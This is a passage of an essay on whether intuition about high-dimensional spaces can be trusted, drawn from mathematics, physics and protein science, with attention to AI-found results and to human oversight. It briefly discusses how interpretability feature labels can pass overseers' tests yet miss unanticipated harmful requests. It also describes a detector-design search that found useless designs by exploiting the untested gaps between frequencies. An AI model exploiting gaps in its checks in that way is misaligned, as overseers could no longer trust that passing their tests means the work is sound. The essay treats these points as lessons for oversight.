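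Prediction tests can also miss rare cases. If a label is right on all 1,000 randomly chosen passages, a researcher can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 passages overall. But a kind of request that occurs once in 100,000 passages has a 1% chance of appearing in that sample. The researcher would need about 300,000 random passages for a 95% chance of including at least one.

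A deliberate search can be far more efficient if someone knows what to look for. To test whether a feature responds to the letters "coff", a person can list every dictionary word that contains them. But nobody can list every way to phrase a harmful request, so a feature labeled "harmful request" may pass every test its overseers devise and still fail to respond to a harmful request they didn't think of.

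## Case histories from mathematics

Mathematicians have studied shapes in more than three dimensions since the mid-1800s and have proved or refuted many of their early guesses. Their successes and mistakes show how reliable spatial intuition can be for specialists who spend their careers on such shapes.

### How mathematicians think about many dimensions

"I live in dimension four," the mathematician Étienne Ghys said in the Science News article *Seeing in four dimensions*. He had been thinking about four-dimensional systems for 30 years, compared with a few weeks of practice in the maze experiments. But the films he made with two colleagues to teach this skill contain only three-dimensional pictures. They begin with an analogy in which flat lizards try to understand a solid object, then show in three ways a four-dimensional shape with 600 tetrahedral sides.

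One way to show a four-dimensional shape is to pass it through ordinary space and watch its slices change. This helps only a little, because people struggle to assemble even a three-dimensional solid from its slices. Showing the shape's shadow as it rotates works better. The most helpful method is *stereographic projection*, which inflates the shape into a ball and projects the lines on its surface from a light at the top. The triangles look curved but are still recognisable. This ranking is based on the experience of people who make films of such shapes, not on tests of viewers.

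In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston lists the spatial sense, including the sense of movement, among the faculties mathematicians use, along with language, logic and a feeling for processes. He thinks people are poor at turning a spatial idea back into a flat image, so mathematicians' figures are usually worse on paper than in their heads. This is a problem for oversight, because a second person can't inspect a picture in someone's head. Harriss and Stange, in *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), caution that people often quote the essay without its context. Thurston was replying to two critics who had complained that he announced a major result without publishing a full proof.

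The MathOverflow thread *Intuitive crutches for higher dimensional thinking*, which 임은천 reposted in 2015, opens with a joke in which a physicist pictures four dimensions as space plus time, while a mathematician finds it easier to imagine n dimensions and set n equal to 4. The person who started the thread objects that the physicist's method isn't enough for problems such as linked spheres. Thurston's essay suggests that the method falls short because people experience time very differently from space (they can't go back in time, for example), even though time is just one more dimension in mathematics.

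In the same thread, the mathematician Terence Tao recommended treating a point with n coordinates as the results of n random trials and using what one knows about averages, which requires no picture of the space. For example, if a point is chosen at random in a cube of side 2 centred on the origin, the square of each coordinate averages 1/3, so by the law of large numbers the point's squared distance from the centre is close to n/3. This explains why almost all of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the largest ball that fits in it, which has radius 1.

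These mathematicians rely on analogies, slices and shadows, and on rules of thumb that they can back up with calculation. None of them reports seeing four dimensions the way they see a chair.

### Pictures that led to correct proofs

Slicing can be part of a rigorous proof if there is an exact rule for putting the slices back together. The four-dimensional ball of radius 1 contains the points with x² + y² + z² + w² ≤ 1. For a fixed w, the remaining three coordinates describe an ordinary ball of radius √(1 − w²). As w runs from −1 to 1, a viewer sees a point grow into a ball of radius 1 and shrink to a point again. Adding up the volumes of these balls gives the four-dimensional volume:

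∫₋₁¹ (4/3)π(1 − w²)^(3/2) dw = (4/3)π × 3π/8 = π²/2, or about 4.93.

The same method leads from four dimensions to five, and so on, because it doesn't depend on anything special about three.

Slicing also shows that a hollow sphere can't trap anything in four dimensions. Suppose the sphere has radius 1 and lies entirely in the slice w = 0, with an object at its centre. The object can move to w = 1, where there is no sphere, then move 2 units sideways and return to w = 0 outside the sphere. Someone who thinks of w as time could easily miss this route, because the last step would mean going back in time.

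A single flat slice is enough to reason about high-dimensional shapes if they are all symmetric about the same axis. *Borsuk number in four dimensions is at most seven* (Arman, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) proves that two balls cover the part of a pair of cones that lies inside a larger ball. The cones open at 45° on either side of an axis. Whether a point lies in any of these four-dimensional shapes depends only on its distance along the axis and its distance from the axis, so a flat drawing with those two distances as coordinates covers every case. The paper includes this drawing and a short algebraic proof. Most of the paper's argument has no such symmetry, so a program checked 23,494 boxes of possible parameters using exact fractions.

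Other drawings serve as blueprints. Thinking 3D's *Visualisation in Modern Geometry* explains that topologists can build any smooth four-dimensional space by attaching handles to a four-dimensional ball. The ball's surface is three-dimensional, so after removing one point they can treat it as ordinary space and draw where the handles go, often as knots. The drawing looks nothing like the four-dimensional space but specifies how to build it. In another branch of geometry, a three-dimensional solid with flat faces can be the blueprint for a six-dimensional shape. The simplest version of this method makes a sphere from a line segment by attaching a circle to every point and shrinking the circle at each end to a single point.

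A picture can also suggest a method that works in hundreds of dimensions. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Boaz Klartag found a much denser way to pack spheres by letting an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, grow at random among the points of a grid without enclosing any of them. This process is easy to draw in the plane, but the drawing doesn't show how large the ellipsoid gets in 100 dimensions. Klartag proved that it sometimes gets large enough to give a packing with about d times as many spheres in d dimensions as most earlier methods could. He at first expected to find a mistake in the argument.

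### Three statements that fail in higher dimensions

| Problem | Statement | True | False | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller (1930) | If equal cubes, all facing the same way, fill space, two of them share a whole face | up to 7 dimensions | from 8 | none |
| Busemann–Petty (1956) | Of two convex bodies, each symmetric about its centre, the one whose central slices are all smaller has the smaller volume | up to 4 | from 5 | none |
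| Borsuk (1933) | One can divide any bounded set in n dimensions into n + 1 parts of smaller diameter | up to 3 | from 9 | 4 to 8 |

Keller conjectured that whenever identical cubes tile a space of any dimension, at least two of them share a complete face. This is easy to believe in the plane, where whole columns of square tiles can slide up or down but the squares within each column still meet edge to edge. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Oskar Perron proved the conjecture for up to six dimensions in 1940. Jeffrey Lagarias and Peter Shor refuted it for ten or more in 1992, and John Mackey for eight or more in 2002. Brakensiek and colleagues, including Mackey, then proved the last remaining case, seven dimensions.

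Mackey's tiling repeats a block of 256 cubes. Eight digits from 0 to 3 specify the position of each cube, in units of half an edge. Any two cubes must differ by exactly 2 in at least one digit, so that they don't overlap, and differ in another digit, so that they don't share a face. Brakensiek and colleagues print the whole counterexample as 256 dice with eight coloured dots each. A reader can check any pair of dice by eye, although there are 32,640 pairs. The picture works in eight dimensions because it shows the cubes' coordinates rather than what the tiling looks like. For seven dimensions, Brakensiek and colleagues had to rule out every possible counterexample, which took a computer search through tens of thousands of cases.

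The low-dimensional cases couldn't have shown that the conjecture would fail in eight dimensions. Hermann Minkowski had made the same conjecture in 1907 for tilings in which the cubes' centres form a regular lattice, and György Hajós proved this version in every dimension in 1942. Both conjectures are true in all the dimensions people can visualize, although the one without the lattice condition fails in higher dimensions.

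The Busemann–Petty problem has a counterexample that a reader can follow with a calculator. Keith Ball proved in 1986 that, in any number of dimensions, no slice through the centre of a cube of volume 1 is larger than √2, or about 1.414. The central slices of a ball of volume 1 are all the same size, which is 1.128 in two dimensions, 1.209 in three, 1.265 in four, 1.405 in nine and 1.420 in ten. In ten dimensions, then, every central slice of the ball is larger than every central slice of the cube. If the ball shrinks very slightly, its slices are still larger than the cube's, but its volume is smaller. A drawing of the three-dimensional case, where the ball's slices are well below √2, gives no sign that they exceed it in higher dimensions.

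The first published answer to the four-dimensional case of this problem was wrong. By 1994, Michael Papadimitrakis and Richard Gardner had found that the statement fails in five dimensions, and Gardner had proved it in three. Gaoyong Zhang then published a result implying that it fails in four. A few years later, Alexander Koldobsky's calculations showed that Zhang had made a mistake about the four-dimensional cube, and in 1999 Zhang proved that the statement is true in four dimensions.

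### Borsuk's question and a set of 321 points

The diameter of a set is the greatest distance between any two of its points. Cutting a disc into three equal sectors gives parts with a smaller diameter than the disc, but two parts are never enough. In n dimensions, n + 1 points that are all the same distance apart need n + 1 parts. Karol Borsuk asked in 1933 whether n + 1 parts are always enough, and by 1955 Julian Perkal and Harold Eggleston had each proved that they are in three dimensions.

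Borsuk's conjecture says that any bounded set in n-dimensional space can be divided into n + 1 parts of smaller diameter. According to Kahn and Kalai, in *A counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture* (1993), mathematicians generally believed it. The conjecture is true in every dimension for convex bodies that are smooth or symmetric about their centre. These include balls, ellipsoids and cubes, so the shapes that first come to mind are not counterexamples. A few mathematicians, including Paul Erdős, suspected that a counterexample might come from combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, and Kahn and Kalai found one there. It had 1,325 dimensions, according to the survey *Some old and new problems in combinatorial geometry I* (2015), and by 2014 others had found one with 64.

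*An AI-Generated Counterexample to Borsuk's Problem in Dimension 63* (2026) extends that work by one dimension. It starts from a known network of 416 nodes, each linked to 100 others, in which no six nodes are all linked to one another. A standard method turns the nodes into points in 65 dimensions, with linked nodes √6 (about 2.45) apart and unlinked nodes √8 (about 2.83) apart. The whole set therefore has diameter √8, and any part with a smaller diameter can contain only mutually linked nodes, so it has at most five points.

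Of the 416 points, 320 lie in a 63-dimensional subspace, where Borsuk's rule allows 64 parts. Each part can hold at most five points, so 64 parts might hold all 320. The paper takes one of the other points, projects it onto the subspace and moves it about 7% further from the origin. It is then exactly √8 from the points it wasn't linked to and closer to the others, so a part still can't hold more than five points. This makes 321 points, and 64 parts can hold at most 320.

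Yibo Ji, who checked and submitted the paper, credits the construction and the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol. The MathWorld entry *Borsuk's Conjecture* credits a 321-point construction in 63 dimensions to Grinsztajn, with help from GPT-5.5 Pro.

A theorem from the 1950s explains why no finite set of points in three-dimensional space is a counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture. Branko Grünbaum, Aladár Heppes and Stefan Straszewicz independently proved that among N points in three dimensions, at most 2N − 2 pairs are separated by the full diameter, the largest distance between any two of the points. The average point therefore belongs to fewer than four such pairs, so some point belongs to at most three. One can set that point aside, divide the rest into four parts that contain no such pair, and then add the point to a part that contains none of its three or fewer partners. The rest can be divided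 by repeating this step, so four parts are always enough.

This limit disappears in four dimensions. Suppose some points lie on a short arc of the circle x² + y² = ½, with the other two coordinates zero, and others lie on a short arc of z² + w² = ½, with the first two zero. The squared distance between a point on one arc and a point on the other is always ½ + ½ = 1, so every such pair is a full diameter apart. Each arc has a smaller diameter than the whole set, so this isn't a counterexample, but it shows that the proof for three dimensions fails in the first dimension people can't see. In the 63-dimensional set, each of the 320 original points is a full diameter away from at least 243 others.

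A plot of the 321 points would be useless for checking the claim, because the distances between them range only from 2.42 to 2.83, and a flat drawing badly distorts so many nearly equal distances.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a nine-dimensional counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture. MathWorld reports that it comes with a proof in Lean, a proof checker. Each point of the set represents a line through the origin in four-dimensional space, and two points are furthest apart when their lines are perpendicular. Ten parts of smaller diameter can't cover the set. The corresponding set for lines in a plane is a circle, for which three parts are enough, as Borsuk expected. For lines in ordinary space, the set already occupies five dimensions. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) points out that the nine-dimensional set is infinite and doesn't provide a finite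 counterexample.

In dimension four, it is still unknown whether five parts are always enough, as Borsuk's rule would require. For more than forty years, mathematicians knew only that nine were enough. They reduced this to eight in May 2026. Arman and colleagues reduced it to seven in October, and Tolmachev's *Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) reduced it to six in November.

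Mathematicians' intuition can also fail in three dimensions. David Gale conjectured that any bounded set in three-dimensional space can be divided into four parts, each with a diameter at most about 88.8% of the original. Voronov refuted this with a set of 101 points in *A counterexample to Gale's conjecture in $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026).

### Whether a diagram can justify a belief

The visible cases persuaded mathematicians who believed Borsuk's rule, but they still called it a conjecture because they didn't count those cases as proof. Philosophers disagree about whether a picture can ever prove a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts James Robert Brown, who holds that some pictures are proofs by themselves, with Neil Tennant, who holds that a proof consists only of sentences, with no proper place for diagrams.

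Formal systems of diagrams provide a strong argument against Tennant's view. Logicians have designed systems in which diagrams take the place of sentences and fixed rules determine how one diagram may follow from another. They have proved that these rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. In one such system, a person can derive Euclid's first theorem, that one can construct an equilateral triangle on any line segment, by checking a series of diagrams. The diagrams are an essential part of this proof, but the person can trust them only because they follow rules that have separately been proved sound.

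Mathematicians rarely use such systems, so they need another way to decide what they can infer from an ordinary drawing. Harriss and Stange describe the philosopher Kenneth Manders's distinction between *exact* and *coexact* claims. A coexact claim remains true if the drawing is slightly inaccurate. In Euclid's construction of an equilateral triangle, two circles of equal radius each pass through the other's centre. A rough sketch is enough to show that the circles cross, but showing that the triangle's sides are equal requires an argument.

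In early computer images of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal in the plane, small specks appeared to be separate from the main shape. Benoit Mandelbrot remarked on them, and after the publisher removed them from the printed image, he drew them back onto reprints by hand. Adrien Douady and John Hubbard then proved that the set is connected, so the specks are joined to the main shape. An image with limited resolution can't establish that two pieces are separate, because a thread thinner than a pixel can join them.

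Richard Schwartz used a coexact claim in a proof about a folded-paper torus, a doughnut shape with flat faces. A computer search produced a model that was very close to the required shape and didn't pass through itself. Schwartz worked out how far the model could change without passing through itself, then proved that a shape with exactly the required properties exists within that range.

Manders's distinction covers small errors in a drawing, but not a change in the number of dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the problem raised by such a change, using a simpler example. Two triangles of dots, each with rows of 1 to 6, fit together into a 6-by-7 rectangle, which shows that 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 6 × 7/2. People readily conclude that the sum up to n is n(n + 1)/2. On a strict view, they have proved this only if they explicitly check that the method works for every n, while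 on a more relaxed view it is enough that they would have noticed if it didn't.

Trusting a pattern after seeing a few cases may be reasonable for rows of dots, but it is risky for dimensions. Borsuk conjectured that any bounded set in n dimensions can be divided into n + 1 parts of smaller diameter, and for about sixty years most mathematicians failed to notice that this is false in some high dimensions. A stricter test is to check that each step of an argument works in every dimension, which doesn't require picturing those dimensions. The slicing method for the ball passes this test because it adds each dimension in the same way. The argument that four parts are enough for a finite set in three dimensions fails the test because it relies on at most 2N − 2 pairs of the N points being the maximum distance apart, and that limit does not hold in four dimensions.

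## Case histories from physics

Physicists can test a picture against measurements. Some pictures are misleading in places, but physicists keep using them because they have rules for what to infer from them. In the 1920s, physicists argued about whether a theory of the atom needed a picture at all.

### Waves against matrices

In 1925, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed *matrix mechanics*, which describes an atom with tables of numbers that don't show where its electrons are. Each entry corresponds to a jump from one energy level to another, which physicists can observe as light of a particular colour.

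Erwin Schrödinger published a rival theory, *wave mechanics*, in 1926. It describes an electron by a wave, called the wave function, which helps people understand why an atom can have only certain energies. Similarly, a guitar string can vibrate in one, two or three half-waves, but not in one and a half, because its ends are fixed. Schrödinger argued that the two theories were equivalent, but wave mechanics was more successful because it suited most physicists' skills much better, according to *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (2018).

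Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics was repulsively abstract, and Heisenberg called Schrödinger's interpretation "crap" in a letter to Wolfgang Pauli. Careers were also at stake. *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) recounts that Wilhelm Wien, a professor who had nearly failed Heisenberg in his doctoral exam, told Heisenberg that Schrödinger's work would soon replace his "atomic mysticism".

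Hendrik Lorentz saw a weakness in Schrödinger's waves within months. In a letter of May 1926 (quoted in Barandes, 2026, *Historical Debates over the Physical Reality of the Wave Function*), he preferred Schrödinger's theory to matrix mechanics for its intuitive clarity, as long as there were only three coordinates. With more, he could not interpret the waves physically and would have to choose matrix mechanics.

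### Why two particles need six dimensions

A sound wave has one pressure at each place in a room, however many instruments are playing. A wave function for two particles has a value for each *pair* of places, with one place for each particle. Specifying a pair of places takes six numbers, so the wave function is defined on a six-dimensional space. For N particles, the space has 3N dimensions. If we divide a room into 1,000 cells, the wave function is a list of 1,000 numbers for one particle, a million for two, and 10³⁰ for ten.

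Schrödinger hoped to get back to ordinary space by averaging. For each particle, this means adding up the squared magnitude of the wave function over all possible positions of the others. The result is a cloud of electric charge in three dimensions, but it loses information, as a projection does. Suppose two particles are each in one of two boxes. In the first case, they are always in different boxes, with both arrangements equally likely. In the second, each is equally likely to be in either box, independently of the other. The average charge in each box is the same in both cases, so the clouds are identical. But the chance of finding both particles in the left box is zero in the first case and 25% in the second.

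The wave function for the 92 electrons of a uranium atom has 276 dimensions, three for each electron. Schrödinger acknowledged in 1926 that the one-electron problem, where the wave has only three dimensions, "tends to mislead us" about this. In 1928 he publicly gave up the idea that the wave is physically real. Barandes argues that the extra dimensions were a key reason why the founders of quantum theory all rejected such a wave. David Bohm revived the idea in the early 1950s, and philosophers still debate it. A wave in 276 dimensions might be real even though nobody can picture it.

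Physicists could still use the equation after the spatial picture failed. As Lorentz had noted, the mathematical problem is the same in principle for any number of coordinates, so they could extend the calculation to more particles.

According to *From Heisenberg to Goedel via Chaitin*, Heisenberg proposed in 1927 that we understand a theory intuitively if we can grasp its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and see that it leads to no contradictions. This was compatible with the disputed German word *Anschaulichkeit*, which *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads* explains as ready comprehensibility, with or without a literal picture. An overseer could meet Heisenberg's standard for a claim about 4,096 dimensions, for instance by working out what it implies in two dimensions.

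### Minkowski's spacetime diagram

In 1908, Hermann Minkowski introduced a drawing that shows space and time together. In its simplest form, position along a line runs across the page and time runs upwards, scaled so that light travels at 45°. The drawing gives reliable durations only with this rule: a clock that moves steadily between two events t years and x light years apart records √(t² − x²) years.

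Suppose one twin stays at home for ten years while the other travels to a point 3 light years away and back at 60% of the speed of light. Each leg takes five years by the clock at home, but the traveller's clock records √(5² − 3²) = 4 years, or eight for the whole trip. On a spacetime diagram, the traveller's bent path is longer than the straight path of the twin at home, 11.7 units against 10. A reader who judges the times by the lengths of these paths will wrongly conclude that the traveller has aged more, because length on the page comes from adding the squares, while the time on the traveller's clock comes from subtracting them.

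Another common mistake is to treat all the events on a horizontal line as simultaneous for both twins, when they are simultaneous only for the twin at home. Whether two paths meet doesn't depend on the observer, and a reader can see this even in a rough sketch if the objects move along a single line. Otherwise, paths that cross on the page may miss each other, because the drawing leaves out two dimensions of space.

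### Feynman's diagrams

Richard Feynman introduced another kind of drawing in the late 1940s to organise calculations about electrons and light. Straight lines represent electrons and wavy lines represent photons, the particles of light. In a simple example, two electrons come in, a wavy line joins them, and two electrons go out.

Each line and junction in a Feynman diagram stands for a mathematical factor. The physicist multiplies the factors and adds up the result over all the momenta that the incoming and outgoing particles leave undetermined, which gives a number called an amplitude. The physicist then adds the amplitudes of all the diagrams with the same incoming and outgoing particles, and squares the size of the total to get the probability of the process.

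A single Feynman diagram has no probability of its own, because physicists add the amplitudes of all the diagrams for a process before squaring the total. If two diagrams have amplitudes 0.3 and −0.3, each alone would give a probability of 9%, but together they give zero. A diagram is therefore not a record of what happened, even though it looks like a picture of one electron emitting a photon and the other absorbing it. Its meaning depends only on how the lines connect, not on their lengths or angles.

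Each loop in a Feynman diagram adds an integral over four dimensions. To calculate the electron's magnetic moment very precisely, physicists have evaluated 12,672 diagrams with five loops, each representing an integral over 20 dimensions before simplification. The diagrams help them list the integrals without leaving any out, and nobody has to imagine a 20-dimensional space. The method works well here because each additional loop makes the contribution much smaller, but it works badly for the forces that hold a proton together, where complicated diagrams matter as much as simple ones.

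### Landscapes with many dimensions

Physicists and chemists often picture the energy of a system, such as a protein, as the height of a landscape. AI researchers picture a network's *loss*, a measure of its errors that training is meant to reduce, in the same way. The network's parameters are the map coordinates, and training moves downhill. On an ordinary landscape, a ball rolling downhill may get stuck in a valley far above the lowest point, so one might expect training to get stuck too.

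A search that moves downhill can stop only where the ground is flat. On a surface with two coordinates, a flat point is a valley floor if the ground curves upwards in both main directions, a peak if it curves downwards in both, and a *saddle*, like a mountain pass, if it curves up in one and down in the other. With n coordinates there are n main directions, and ignoring curvatures of exactly zero, a flat point is a valley floor only if the ground curves upwards in all of them. If each direction's curvature were up or down by an independent coin toss, a quarter of flat points would be valley floors in two dimensions, about 0.1% in ten, and one in 10¹²³³ in 4,096.

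The signs aren't independent, however, and a standard model in which the curvatures come from a random matrix makes valley floors even rarer. For two coordinates, the matrix has rows (a, b) and (b, c), and the two curvatures are m + r and m − r, where

m = (a + c)/2 and r = √(((a − c)/2)² + b²).

Both are positive only if m is larger than r. In this model, the three numbers m, (a − c)/2 and b are the components of an arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction in three-dimensional space. m is larger than r when the arrow lies within 45° of the first axis, which is true of only 14.6% of directions. If independent coin tosses decided the two signs, both would be positive 25% of the time.

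The reason is that r is rarely close to zero, so the two curvatures tend to be well apart. With n curvatures, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs tends to be well apart. David Dean and Satya Majumdar calculated in 2006 that for large n the probability that all the curvatures are positive falls roughly as exp(−0.275n²). In 100 dimensions this probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas it would be about 10⁻³⁰ if an independent coin toss set the sign of each curvature.

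There are still valleys, because a landscape's curvatures depend on height. In a random landscape with many dimensions, the curvatures at a flat point are spread around a central value that rises as the height falls. Suppose they range from −2 to 2 at some height. If the whole range shifts up by 1, about 20% are still negative, and if it shifts up by more than 2, none are. Flat points high up are therefore almost all saddles, and most valley floors are nearly as low as the lowest point.

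Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) applied this reasoning to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, arguing that saddles were a more serious obstacle to training than bad valleys. The ground around a saddle can be so level that training seems to have reached a valley floor. For example, if a search starts a millionth of a unit from a saddle and each step increases the distance by 0.1%, it takes about 13,800 steps to get one unit away.

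Dauphin and colleagues also proposed a method for escaping saddle points. Newton's method, a standard technique, divides the slope in each main direction by the curvature. Where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step and leads the search towards the saddle. The new method ignores the curvature's minus sign, so the search moves away from the saddle. They reported better results than with the usual methods.

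### Pictures of the training loss

Pictures of the loss can mislead even for a network with only two parameters. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its output should equal its input, so the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The gradient is zero only at the origin, which is a saddle, and on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

The network computes the same thing at two points on the curve, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but across the valley the loss curves 50 times as sharply at the second point. Researchers have often suspected that networks in sharp valleys do worse on new data, but plots of these two points would show a difference in sharpness that has nothing to do with what the network does.

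*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) plotted the loss along two random directions from a trained network and introduced a correction, *filter normalisation*. The correction scales each direction so that its components are in proportion to the size of the corresponding groups of weights. In the example, a step that changes w₁ by 10% then also changes w₂ by 10%, up or down, and the two points give identical plots. Sharpness in the corrected plots correlated well with errors on new data, while uncorrected plots could be very misleading. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the correction still fails for some networks, because it limits changes in the weights but not in the outputs of the layers.

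Even a correctly scaled plot is a two-dimensional slice through a space with millions of dimensions. The curvature along a random direction is close to the average of all the curvatures. If 4,000 curvatures are +1 and 96 are −1, the average is 0.95, and almost every random slice through this saddle looks like a valley. A single direction in which the loss curves downwards is enough to show that it is a saddle. A program can search for one, and anyone can then check it by calculating the loss a short distance to either side. Plots of the training path have a different problem, which is that PCA can produce smooth curves from noise.

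Slices can also show barriers that a search could go around. In the small network, the straight line from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10) crosses a ridge where the loss is about 600, but the curve w₁w₂ = 1 connects the two points without the loss rising. Researchers have found similar curved routes between the solutions that large networks reach in separate training runs. They have also found that most curvatures of a trained network are close to zero and a few are large, which doesn't match the simple random-matrix model. Few researchers now regard isolated bad valleys as the main obstacle to training large networks. However, mathematicians can construct networks that have bad valleys, so counting dimensions doesn't guarantee that a particular search will succeed.

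### AI-designed experiments with light

Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* recounts how, in early 2016, the physicist Mario Krenn looked over the output of MELVIN, a program that combined standard optical components into new quantum experiments. One solution made so little sense to him that he first suspected a bug. Anyone can draw such an experiment on a flat page, but the drawing doesn't show how the light's many possible paths interfere, and the result depends on that interference.

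A later program, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph, a drawing of points joined by lines. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a better way to entangle two particles that have never interacted. The program's design looked nothing like the method physicists had known since 1993. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The design was simpler than the old one and used an idea from another area of optics. The group confirmed it with a separate mathematical analysis. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and reported in December 2024 that it worked.

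Some of the explanations are short enough to check by hand. PyTheus had found graphs that produce *NOON states*, in which N photons are all in one beam or all in the other, in a quantum superposition. Such states are useful for precise measurements. Mahmoudi, Ahmadi and Nouroozi (2026), in *From Machine-Discovered Graphs to Analytic NOON State Families*, worked out why the graphs succeed. In the graph for three photons, sources create two pairs of photons, and a detector must register one of the four. If a and b stand for a photon in the first and second beam, the remaining three photons are described, up to a constant, by

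(a² + b² − ab)(a + b) = a³ + b³.

Multiplying out the left side also gives a²b and ab², the unwanted cases with photons in both beams. Each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two copies cancel, in the same way that two of Feynman's diagrams can.

Mahmoudi and colleagues then derived rules for any number of photons, so nobody has to run a new search for each number. They also proved that, in a broad class of such experiments, detectors must register at least N − 2 additional photons, and that their designs meet this minimum. Arlt, Krenn and colleagues have trained a language model to write a Python program for a whole family of experiments. People can read such a program and test it on small cases.

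### AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors

The LIGO detectors in the United States sense gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space, by comparing laser light from two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) describes a search for better layouts. The search started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, with up to 187 adjustable numbers for a three-by-three grid and 463 for a five-by-five one. Making a mirror fully transparent removes it, so a program can change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers.

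The program Urania ran about a thousand searches in parallel, starting from thousands of initial designs. It added noise to help the searches escape local valleys, so these valleys were a practical concern despite the many dimensions. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found at least 50 designs that outperformed LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first tuned Voyager's settings for each target.

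| Target | Frequencies searched | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

These are the gains at the best frequency. For neutron stars, the average gain was a factor of 4.1. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect sources 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume and might detect about 69 times as many events. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* gives a lower figure, about 50. The estimated gain for the existing LIGO detectors is much smaller. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that they would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive if the program's ideas had been available when they were built.

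Adhikari also said that the first designs were a mess, without symmetry or beauty, and that it took months to understand one of them. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers set one component after another to its extreme value and removed it if the sensitivity hardly changed. They explained three simplified designs in detail:

- The general-purpose design sends lasers into the arms from the side and passes the signal through an additional 3-kilometre cavity. This uses the light's own pressure on the mirrors to reduce noise, much as in a scheme that physicists had proposed decades earlier.
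- The supernova design contains a small cavity with 10-gram mirrors. When the researchers gave all the mirrors infinite mass in the simulation, so that light could not push them, a thousandfold amplification of the signal disappeared.
- The neutron-star design was the least intuitive. Simplifying it enough to explain it halved its sensitivity.

Many of the other designs still rely on tricks that physicists can't explain, Hanks writes in The Debrief. The researchers can check what those designs would achieve without understanding them, because the simulator, Finesse, calculates a detector's noise and signal from known physics.

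However, the simulation checks only what the researchers set it up to calculate. Urania tested each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, it found useless designs that were sensitive in very narrow bands at exactly the tested frequencies. The simplified designs also turned out to have far too much thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. The researchers had to redesign them with longer cavities, and the general-purpose design still needs better coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies.

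Caltech Experimental Gravity lists effects that the search does not yet include, such as control of the mirrors' alignment, and cautions that adding them may change which designs are best. Some beam splitters would also have to match their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1%. Because the simulator is slow, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes training neural networks to approximate it. A search could exploit errors in the approximation, just as Urania exploited the gaps between frequencies, so the final designs still need a run in the full simulator.

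## Case histories from protein science

Protein science is a good test of spatial intuition because experiments can often show whether a picture was right. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins work only when the chain folds into a particular shape. Researchers have used physical models to guess these shapes since the 1930s. Today AI systems predict them, and people must decide which predictions to trust.

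### Three spaces for one molecule

A folded protein is a three-dimensional object, but the space of shapes that a chain of 100 amino acids could take has at least 200 dimensions, because the backbone can rotate about two bonds in each amino acid. Each position in the chain can hold any of 20 kinds of amino acid, so the space of sequences for a chain of this length contains 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possibilities.

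A protein sequence folds into a given shape only if all the other shapes it could take are less favourable or out of reach. A model shows just one shape, so a person can find a fault in it by eye, such as two overlapping atoms, but cannot confirm by eye that the protein will fold that way.

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, estimated that a protein chain of 150 units has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations, although a real protein folds within seconds and has time to try at most about 10⁸ of them. If each of the 200 backbone angles in a chain of 100 units has three stable values, the chain has 3²⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 3 × 10⁹⁵. Trying them all at a rate of 10¹³ per second would take about 10⁷⁵ years.

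This calculation, known as Levinthal's paradox, shows that proteins don't search at random. Levinthal proposed that neighbouring units quickly form stable local structures, which guide the rest of the folding. A modest bias toward the correct angles is enough to make the search fast. If each of the 200 angles independently has its correct value 90% of the time instead of a third of the time, all are correct about once in 1.4 billion tries, or about every 0.14 milliseconds. This bias requires an energy penalty of only about 3kT for each wrong value, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. Rose, in *Protein folding*, credits Zwanzig and colleagues with showing that a suitably biased search resolves the paradox.

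### A helix made from paper

Linus Pauling said that he discovered the most common structure in proteins, the alpha helix, while in bed with a cold. He drew a protein chain on paper and twisted the paper to imitate the bonds.

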